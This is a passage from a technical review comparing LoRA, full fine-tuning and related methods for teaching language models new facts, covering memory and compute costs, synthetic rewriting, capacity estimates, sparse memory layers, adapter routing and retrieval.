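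Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. Later experiments suggest that the first conclusion is too pessimistic about fine-tuning. In Zheng and colleagues' 2026 study of invented map data, small adapters recalled more than 90% of new facts when tested with new wording. But learning new facts also has side effects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which it made the answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. This fits Pletenev and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, which answered "Alençon" to thousands of unrelated questions.

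A model may still hold a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly after fine-tuning. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) tests whether a fine-tuned model can still recognize the right answers to questions that it gets wrong but the base model answered correctly. O'Neill and colleagues found signs of such hidden knowledge in their sequence of 20 facts. They looked at facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but eventually got wrong on every question. Teaching each fact had made its statement more probable, and a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. Much of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a loss of access to facts the model still holds, which could be easier to repair than the loss of the facts themselves.

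### When lower loss brings no more knowledge

Most teams doing continued pretraining assume that the model is learning the domain as long as the loss falls. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi tested that assumption in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (January 2026). They collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places and replaced the versions in a public pretraining dataset with the latest ones. After every pass through the pages, they asked the model 1,000 questions and scored how many words of the correct answers appeared in its replies.

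Llama-3.2-1B scored 30% before training. With ordinary LoRA, it scored 35% after two passes and 40% after four, then stayed at 40% to the end of the tenth. Perplexity kept falling throughout, from 11.66 after two passes to 10.30 after ten. The team also tried four changes to the training, all with LoRA. These are the results after ten passes:

| Training | Perplexity | Fact score | General tests |
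|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 30% | 50% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 10.30 | 40% | 26% |
| Marking names of people and places with tags | 5.74 | 33% | 26% |
| Skipping subjects the model had just learned | 10.13 | 39% | 31% |
| Penalty for moving away from the previous pass | 10.40 | 36% | 35% |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model | 13.33 | 32% | 49% |

No method both learned many facts and kept the model's general abilities. The tagged text has a much lower perplexity partly because the tags are easy to predict, so its perplexity isn't comparable with the others.

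With the right Wikipedia page in the prompt, the base model's fact score was about 60%, so ordinary LoRA achieved about a third of the possible gain. Larger models did worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA cut perplexity from 7.16 to 5.56 between the second and tenth passes, but the fact score ended at 51%, one point below its starting value. OLMo-7B's score rose from 41% to 45% after two passes and then fell to 35%.

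The adapter probably did not run out of capacity. The team also trained the small model for 100 passes over just the 100 main pages. The fact score peaked at 37 to 38% within five passes, then fell to 20 to 23%, well below where it started. The rank-64 adapter had nearly 7 million weights, far more than it needed to store the answers to ten questions per page.

The training seems to have damaged the model, which scored 26% on the general tests, no better than guessing. Mousavi and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure they later found unreliable. They also trained instruction-tuned models on plain text without the chat format those models expect, and they adapted only two of the attention matrices, although adapters on the MLP layers store facts better. The study is therefore good evidence that loss can fall even when a model fails to learn, but it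 is weak evidence of how much LoRA can learn, and it didn't test full fine-tuning.

Doll and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their November 2026 study of German medical text, where a judge model's preference for the trained model's answers levelled off long before the trained model's medical knowledge did. The shift in the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which can be measured without a judge, also reached 90% of its final value early, after a median of 1.9 billion training tokens. The team seems to have trained all the weights, since the computation they report matches the usual estimate for full fine-tuning. After each stage, they merged the trained model with the original to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

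The researchers also scored the models on 180 medical conversations using criteria written by doctors. Only two of the eight models improved, the two with the clearest gains on multiple-choice questions. The better of them, Qwen2.5-7B, rose only from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of 1. The exact scores are uncertain because the test was small and most of the conversations were machine translations. Still, a hospital that judged these models by how well their answers read would have stopped training too early or trusted them too much.

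### Rewriting a small corpus

Varied text is easy to find for famous subjects, but a company's manuals may state each fact only once. One remedy is to have another model write more varied text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in each document, then writes new passages about how small groups of them are related in that document. A fact that appeared once in the original now appears in many contexts and from different angles. The model being taught then undergoes ordinary continued pretraining on the new passages.

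The team used GPT-4 to turn 1.3 million tokens of books and articles into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, then trained Llama 3 8B on it, seemingly updating all the weights. The model then answered questions about the original documents without seeing them. Its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the synthetic text doubled. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the method again, the model achieved 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the documents at hand. Repeatedly rephrasing the documents helped much less.

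Back and colleagues found that rewriting also helps adapters. For their PaperQA test, they trained rank-16 adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers, using either the original text or material that GPT-4.1 had written from it. Another model graded answers to 450 questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training text | Average tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
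| 40 questions and answers | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original text with the questions | 1,841 | 6.30 | 5.37 |
| Eight summaries with the questions | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| All of these, with four rewrites | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Question-and-answer data nearly doubled Llama's score but helped Qwen much less. Part of the benefit comes from matching the format of the test. Each short introduction has 40 training questions and 30 test questions, so many probably cover the same facts. Summaries and rewrites don't have this advantage, yet training on either alone still clearly beat training on the original text.

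Dense, well-organized data probably matters because it makes the stored facts easier to access. Back and colleagues attribute its importance to an adapter's limited capacity, but an introduction of about 950 tokens fills only a tiny fraction of a rank-16 adapter. Too little repetition doesn't explain the original text's poor results either, since every adapter trained for 1,000 steps.

The quality of the questions can matter as much as their number. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) trained adapters on the MLP layers of a Google Gemma model to answer questions about 15 documents. Shortening the answers to at most six words and dropping trivia raised accuracy from 57.7% to 85.7%. Some of that gain may come from an easier test, because the number of test questions also changed between runs. Adding EntiGraph-style passages did not improve accuracy further, perhaps because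 the eight differently worded questions for each fact already gave the training data enough variety.

These results cast further doubt on the claim in *Industrial-Instruction* that LoRA can't affect a model's knowledge. On one of the paper's test sets, full fine-tuning raised all three scores by about 14 points, but giving the models retrieved passages from the documents changed the scores by less than one point. Unless the retrieval was poor, missing facts weren't the main obstacle, and full fine-tuning may have taught the model how to answer that kind of question.

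### Paraphrases and the capacity they need

A 350-fold increase in text may not require a much larger adapter or full fine-tuning, because most of the added tokens carry no new facts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, each of the six facts about a person can be stated in about 50 ways, and the facts can come in any order. That allows 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, different biographies of one person, all with the same content.

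The facts take about 48 bits to store, however many biographies the training set contains. The wording is extra information:

$$\log_2(50^6 \times 6!) \approx 43 \text{ bits per biography}$$

A model that learned the facts about one person and treated the wording of the biographies as unpredictable would need about 48 bits. Memorizing 40 biographies of that person word for word would add about 43 bits for each one, for a total of nearly 1,800. The usual estimate from the training loss includes those 43 bits for every new biography, even after the model has learned all the facts, so its error grows with each paraphrase.

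Assuming 1 bit of information per token, Yang and colleagues' synthetic text would fill an adapter of about rank 83 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the original documents would fit in a rank-1 adapter. The rank needed in practice is probably much closer to 1. It may be somewhat higher than the documents alone suggest because GPT-4 can add its own knowledge, and an adapter trained repeatedly on the same paraphrases may start to memorize their wording.

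A low capacity estimate doesn't guarantee that a very small adapter will train well. Figuerola Hurtado's rank-64 adapters recalled 71% of the facts from 25 documents but only 50% from 50 documents. Doubling the rank raised recall on the 50 documents to 64%. He attributes the drop to the adapter being full, but the number of test questions suggests that 50 documents yielded fewer than 7,000 facts. Even at 100 bits each, these would take up less than 1% of what an adapter with 103 million weights can hold. The larger adapter may instead have done better because it learned faster. The learning rate also mattered. On 99 documents, a rank-256 adapter recalled 47% of the facts at the rate used for rank 128, and 62% at half that rate.

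For a small corpus, the size of the original documents is a better starting point for estimating the LoRA capacity needed than the size of their rewritten version. If Hitachi rewrote its software manuals into ten times as much text, the usual estimate of the required rank on Llama-3.1-8B would rise from 4 to about 33, even though the manuals would contain no more facts.

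## What does full fine-tuning cost, and which methods fall between the two?

Full fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights takes about 128 GB of memory before the model processes any text, while LoRA at rank 16 takes about 17 GB. LoRA's savings in computing time are much less certain. Several newer methods are designed to keep some of LoRA's savings while helping the model learn more or forget less. Retrieval avoids storing the facts in the weights.

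### Memory

Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every trained weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. At four bytes per number, a trained weight takes 4 bytes for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the averages, or 16 in all. A frozen weight needs only its value, which usually takes 2 bytes. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives:

| What is trained | Frozen weights | Trained weights at 16 bytes each | Total |
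|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | none | 8 billion: 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 16 GB | 44 million: 0.7 GB | 17 GB |
| Rank-256 adapter | 16 GB | 0.70 billion: 11 GB | 27 GB |

The large GPUs (graphics processors) that train these models often have 80 GB of memory, so either adapter fits on one, but full fine-tuning needs at least two. QLoRA reduces the total further by storing each frozen weight in four bits, which shrinks the frozen weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB.

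Splitting the numbers across many GPUs makes the difference in memory matter less for a small model. Full fine-tuning of the eight-billion-weight model takes 16 GB on each of eight GPUs. For a model with 70 billion weights, it would take 140 GB on each, which doesn't fit. LoRA would take about 19 GB on each if it trained 1% as many weights as the model has.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients. Both methods need them, and their memory use grows with batch size and text length. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on eight 80 GB GPUs, LoRA used about 40% less than full fine-tuning with small batches but only about 15% less with larger ones.

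### Computing time

On paper, LoRA also saves up to a third of the arithmetic. Take a square weight matrix with N rows and N columns, processing one token. The forward pass takes N² multiplications. The backward pass takes another N² to carry the gradient to earlier layers and N² more to work out the gradient for the matrix's own weights, for a total of 3N². LoRA skips the last part because the matrix is frozen. Its two thin matrices contain 2NR weights at rank R, and each of those weights needs three multiplications, which adds 6NR. The ratio of LoRA's arithmetic to that of full fine-tuning is therefore

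$$\frac{2N^2+6NR}{3N^2}=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2R}{N}$$

For N = 4,096, LoRA needs 0.67 times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 0.79 times as much at rank 256. The two need equal amounts at about rank 683, and LoRA needs more at higher ranks. Thinking Machines, which derived the formula, concludes that LoRA will often learn more than full fine-tuning with the same amount of computation.

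Measured training times don't show this saving. Öncel and colleagues found no measurable speed-up from LoRA in continued pretraining. In Biderman and colleagues' tests, LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning, and higher ranks were slower still. When Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on medical text in *ADEPT*, LoRA took 2–11% longer than full fine-tuning on each.

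The formula counts multiplications, but a GPU handles a few large matrices more efficiently than many thin ones, and LoRA's extra steps move more intermediate results through memory. Biderman and colleagues used a standard software library without optimizing it, so better code might recover some of the theoretical saving. For now, LoRA saves money mainly by needing fewer GPUs, and it is unlikely to finish sooner for someone who already has enough GPUs for full fine-tuning.

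### Serving many versions

A trained rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 88 MB to store at 2 bytes per weight, compared with 16 GB for a fully fine-tuned copy. A company that needs a separate version for each of 100 customers could store one base model and 100 adapters in about 25 GB, compared with 1,600 GB for 100 full copies.

Thinking Machines note that one server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for different ones in the same batch. Popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang support this. Batches that mix very different ranks can leave GPUs underused, which is a reason to keep the adapters small and similar in size.

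Separate adapters also make a bad update easy to undo, since unloading the adapter restores the base model. With full fine-tuning, the operator has to keep a 16 GB copy of every version they might need again.

### What builders of domain models chose

For a small model, memory may not be the deciding factor. Full fine-tuning of three billion weights takes about 48 GB before activations, which fits on one 80 GB GPU. *LLiMba* used full fine-tuning for its Sardinian model of that size because of Biderman and colleagues' results, and Doll and colleagues seem to have used it for their German medical models too.

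After testing a narrower medical task, Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, instead suggests adapters of rank 8 or 16 for production. It trained a clinical scribe on examples with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000.

The result fits the capacity estimate surprisingly well. At 1 bit per token, 30,000 outputs hold about 30 million bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-4 adapter could store about 22 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 44 million. The match may be luck, since a scribe's output depends heavily on its input and probably contains less than 1 bit of new information per token. The result also comes from a vendor's own test of one task, and most of the facts the scribe needs are in the prompt.

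### Full-rank training with less memory

ReLoRA and GaLore try to make high-rank changes without the memory cost of full fine-tuning. Unlike MoRA, they spread the change over time.

ReLoRA trains adapters one after another, merging each into the model before starting the next. Sixteen rank-256 adapters could together change a 4,096-wide matrix in every direction, but training would need memory for only one adapter at a time. After each merge, ReLoRA clears most of the optimizer's running averages, which would otherwise push the new adapter towards the old one's directions. It also lowers the learning rate and gradually raises it again. The original recipe was designed for training models from scratch and begins with ordinary full training.

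In Jiang and colleagues' domain tests, however, ReLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA. It also loses LoRA's easy rollback, because each merge changes the base weights.

GaLore, a method from 2024, trains the original weights but compresses what the optimizer has to remember. For each weight matrix, it finds the strongest r directions in the gradient G and puts them in a thin matrix P. Adam then works on a compressed gradient, and GaLore expands the result to update the full matrix:

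$$\tilde{G}=P^{\top}G,\qquad \Delta W=-\eta\,P\,\text{Adam}(\tilde{G})$$

Here η is the learning rate. GaLore recomputes P from the current gradient every few hundred steps. Each update has a low rank, but the updates point in different directions over time and can add up to a high-rank change.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, Adam normally stores 33.6 million numbers. GaLore at rank 256 stores 2.1 million, plus another million for P. But the optimizer's averages account for only half of the 128 GB in the earlier calculation. The weights and their gradients still take 64 GB, unless the program updates each layer as soon as its gradient is ready and then discards the gradient.

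GaLore performed nearly as well as ordinary training, and clearly better than LoRA or ReLoRA, when used to pretrain models with up to a billion weights from scratch. That is encouraging for very large corpora, but it is little evidence of how well GaLore teaches new facts to a model that has already been extensively pretrained. GaLore also does nothing to protect old knowledge, since every original weight can change.

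### Adapters in little-used directions

*MiCA Learns More Knowledge Than LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, from April 2026, restricts an adapter to directions that the base model hardly uses, in the hope that new knowledge will interfere less with old. For each chosen weight matrix, MiCA uses singular value decomposition to find the r output directions with the smallest singular values, along which the matrix has little effect. These directions become LoRA's matrix B. MiCA freezes B and trains only A, which starts at zero. The correction can therefore change the output only along those directions. Freezing B also roughly halves the number of trainable weights at a given rank.

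The paper's largest gain was on the German history book on which LoRA and full fine-tuning barely beat guessing. MiCA answered 39.2% of the 102 questions correctly, nine or ten points more than either, while the untrained chat model scored 27.4%. The abstract's claim of up to 5.9 times more knowledge matches these figures, since MiCA gained 11.8 points and LoRA gained 2.0. But LoRA's gain was only two questions, so one more correct answer would have lowered the ratio to about 4, and one fewer would have raised it to about 12.

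A smaller experiment had more repetitions. The training text was ten OpenAI blog posts and GPT-4 paraphrases of them, and the test had 300 multiple-choice questions. These are averages over eight runs:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| LoRA | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| MiCA | 61.3% | 75.6% |

MiCA did better than LoRA on both models, and on Llama it had about 4 million trainable weights to LoRA's 67 million. To check whether the little-used directions matter, the researchers also fixed B to the strongest directions and to random ones in Qwen. Those versions scored 74.2% and 73.8%, so choosing the little-used directions seems to help, but only by four to six questions out of 300.

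The baselines are too weak to support the paper's title. LoRA adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, where adapters store facts poorly. In the blog experiment, α was fixed at 16, so Llama's best LoRA adapter, at rank 128, had a scaling factor of only 0.125. Full fine-tuning appears only in the book experiment. Its best run made one pass through the text, which gives a model little chance to memorize facts, while the best LoRA and MiCA runs made eight. MiCA may be a better way to use a small attention adapter, but the study doesn't show that it beats a well-trained adapter on the MLP layers.

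### Added layers

ADEPT adds layers to the model to hold new knowledge. To choose where to put them, Zhang and colleagues skip each existing layer in turn and measure how much the loss rises on 580 general-knowledge questions in English and Chinese. They copy the layers that raise the loss least when skipped, usually four, and insert the copies into the model. Each copy's output starts at zero, so the enlarged model initially behaves exactly like the original.

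Training then changes only the copies, at different speeds. ADEPT divides each copied layer into units, such as one attention matrix or one MLP matrix, and uses gradients to estimate how important each unit is to general knowledge. A unit with importance I gets the learning rate

$$\eta_{\text{unit}}=2\,(1-I)\,\eta_{\text{base}}$$

Important units therefore change slowly and the others quickly. The program recalculates the importance every 500 steps.

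Zhang and colleagues compared ADEPT with full fine-tuning, rank-256 or rank-512 LoRA, and LLaMA-Pro, an earlier method that spaces new layers evenly through the model. They trained for three passes on about 16 billion tokens of English and Chinese medical text. The medical figures below are averages of three tests, two of them in Chinese. MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, medical | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, medical | Llama-3-8B, MMLU |
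|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.1% | 76.9% | 46.9% | 65.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.1% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| LoRA | 78.9% | 76.6% | 54.4% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-Pro | 79.2% | 76.6% | 53.7% | 64.2% |
| ADEPT | 81.6% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 65.2% |

ADEPT learned slightly more than full fine-tuning, forgot almost nothing, and took about half as long to train. Most of the copied layers are near the end of the model, so the backward pass doesn't have to run through every layer.

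LoRA's eight-point deficit on Llama is weaker evidence for full fine-tuning on a large corpus than it looks, because the comparison was unfair to LoRA. Every method used the same learning rate, 0.00003, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one than full fine-tuning. The batches were also 16 times the size at which Thinking Machines saw LoRA's disadvantage shrink. Full fine-tuning also slightly lowered the medical average of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

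For Qwen3-1.7B, the paper's five LoRA scores after medical training match, to two decimal places, those of a version of ADEPT without the added layers. Two different methods would almost never match so exactly, so at least one set is probably wrong.

ADEPT's low forgetting was measured on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, and the method chooses which layers to copy using questions from the development sets of the same two benchmarks. No test question leaks into training, but the method protects the kind of knowledge it is later scored on.

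The choice of layers may matter less than the varying learning rates. On Qwen3-1.7B, copying the least important layers but training them at an ordinary rate gave a medical average of 59.9%, no better than the 60.2% from copying evenly spaced layers. It preserved more general knowledge, scoring 61.6% on MMLU compared with 59.8%. Adding the varying rates raised the medical average to about 62.7%.

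Unlike a merged LoRA adapter, the added layers make the finished model larger. The medical version of Llama has eight layers added to the original 32, so it has about a fifth more weights and needs about a fifth more compute for each answer. By the same memory rule as before, training those layers takes about 44 GB, well above what a rank-256 adapter needs but only a third of what full fine-tuning needs.

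### Sparse memory layers

A sparse memory layer goes further by changing only the small part of the model used for a particular fact. Lin and colleagues replaced the middle MLP block of their 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token, the layer compares the token's list of numbers with the keys in four separate lookups, picks the 32 best matches in each, and combines their values. Each token therefore uses at most 128 slots.

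Training all the slots that a new fact uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some of them also handle grammar or common knowledge. Lin and colleagues choose which to train with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. The score of slot i is

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch uses the slot, |B| is the number of batches in a sample of general web text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that use it. The sample has 1,000 batches. A slot that appears in all of them scores log(1), or zero, however often the new fact uses it. For a slot that appears in none, the logarithm is 6.9. Only the values in the highest-scoring slots can change.

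When teaching single facts, the researchers trained 500 slots at each step, or about half a million of the table's billion numbers. Far fewer were often enough. For example, the model could correctly answer a question about the swimmer's drug ban after only 25 slots were changed. When the researchers ranked slots only by how often the current batch used them, without the comparison with general text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. With the comparison, it forgot far less than after full fine-tuning or LoRA.

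But ordinary models have no such table, and Lin and colleagues pretrained theirs with one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried to add memory to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced the MLP blocks in three layers with untrained memory tables and trained the tables on general conversations to repair the damage. Then they taught the model 1,000 trivia questions.

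They also tested another way of choosing slots, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\text{score}(i)=p_{\text{batch}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{general}}(i)}$$

The p's are the slot's share of use in the current batch and in general text. This rule resembles TF-IDF but gives extra weight to slots that the current batch uses heavily. The original rule preserved general knowledge better on TriviaQA, but the new rule did better on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions.

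With either rule, the model learned more than with full fine-tuning and lost less of its math ability. But it learned so little from full fine-tuning in these runs that the settings may have been poor, and Goyal and colleagues didn't test LoRA. Removing three MLP blocks also removes some of the model's knowledge before the new training starts, and a fair measure of forgetting should include that loss. Sparse memory looks promising for a steady stream of small updates, but most people would have to rebuild their model to use it.

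### Several adapters and a router

Training a separate adapter for each document or subject can give an ordinary model a similar separation. A router then selects the adapter to load for each question. Back and colleagues tested this on the 64,000-token phone book that had overloaded a single rank-32 adapter. They split it into eight parts and trained a rank-4 adapter on each, so the total number of trainable weights stayed the same. With the right adapter loaded for every question, accuracy stayed high.

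The researchers see this as a way to get more capacity from the same number of weights. But the single adapter was far from full, so repetition may matter more than capacity. If each small adapter trained for as many steps as the large one, it went through its part of the phone book eight times as often.

The test also assumed a perfect router. Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each of 15 research papers and chose between them by using an embedding model to turn texts into lists of numbers and find the closest match. This system did worse on questions about the papers than one adapter trained on all of them. An adapter for the wrong paper is useless and may be harmful, whereas the single adapter was at least trained on the right material. Three other routers, which choose an adapter based on the model's internal numbers for each token, didn't reliably do better on longer documents.

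Merging the three most likely adapters made up for much of this loss. With TIES, the best merging method, the routed system matched the single adapter. TIES drops each adapter's smallest changes and resolves conflicts where adapters change a weight in opposite directions. But merging also causes interference of its own. Even when the researchers merged only adapters relevant to the question, scores fell steadily as the number of adapters rose from one to five. A router therefore works best when each question clearly belongs to one subject, such as a product line or a particular customer, and the user or the software can identify it.

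### Leaving the facts outside the model

Retrieval avoids the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. A hospital that changes a drug protocol only has to replace the document. Lin and colleagues, whose own method stores facts in weights, call retrieval the natural solution for factual tasks today.

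Back and colleagues compared it with adapters on two sets of questions about long texts. NarrativeQA contains open questions about stories, and answers are scored by word overlap with a reference answer. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about articles, and guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | Qwen3-8B, NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B, QuALITY |
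|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.1 | 32.0% | 16.4 | 26.1% |
| Single adapter | 27.1 | 42.4% | 25.8 | 44.1% |
| One adapter chosen by router | 20.0 | 37.8% | 19.1 | 39.5% |
| Three routed adapters, merged | 22.4 | 42.4% | 21.2 | 46.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 29.2 | 63.8% | 31.2 | 64.5% |
| Whole text in the prompt | 33.8 | 70.2% | 35.2 | 72.9% |
| Whole text and three merged adapters | 38.8 | 69.2% | 37.2 | 76.3% |

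Retrieval beat every adapter used without the text, by about 20 points on QuALITY. Putting the whole text in the prompt did better still, probably because many questions depend on several passages that are far apart. Using merged adapters along with the full text helped in three of the four cases.

It is less clear how well a single adapter works with retrieved passages. On QuALITY, the paper reports identical scores for the adapter with and without the passages, for all four models tested. Either the passages never changed the overall score, which is hard to believe given how much they help the base model, or the table contains a copying error.

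Retrieval depends on how well the model uses what it reads. With Llama-3.2-1B, the single adapter scored 23.8 on NarrativeQA and retrieval scored 21.9. On QuALITY, this small model did little better than guessing with either method. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so a better way to train the facts into the weights might also have narrowed the gap.

Adapters can be faster than putting the source text in every prompt when people ask many questions about the same material, because the model doesn't have to read thousands of extra tokens each time. For 30 questions about one story, even the system with several adapters took less total time once the adapters were in GPU memory. That total apparently leaves out the time to train them, which would take many more questions to recover.

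Retrieval also can't supply everything that training does. At Hitachi, the base model failed many support questions even with the right passages in its prompt, because it also had to reason from them. Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval would suit coding and reasoning, where a model needs to learn from its past mistakes and the experience that would help is hard to look up.
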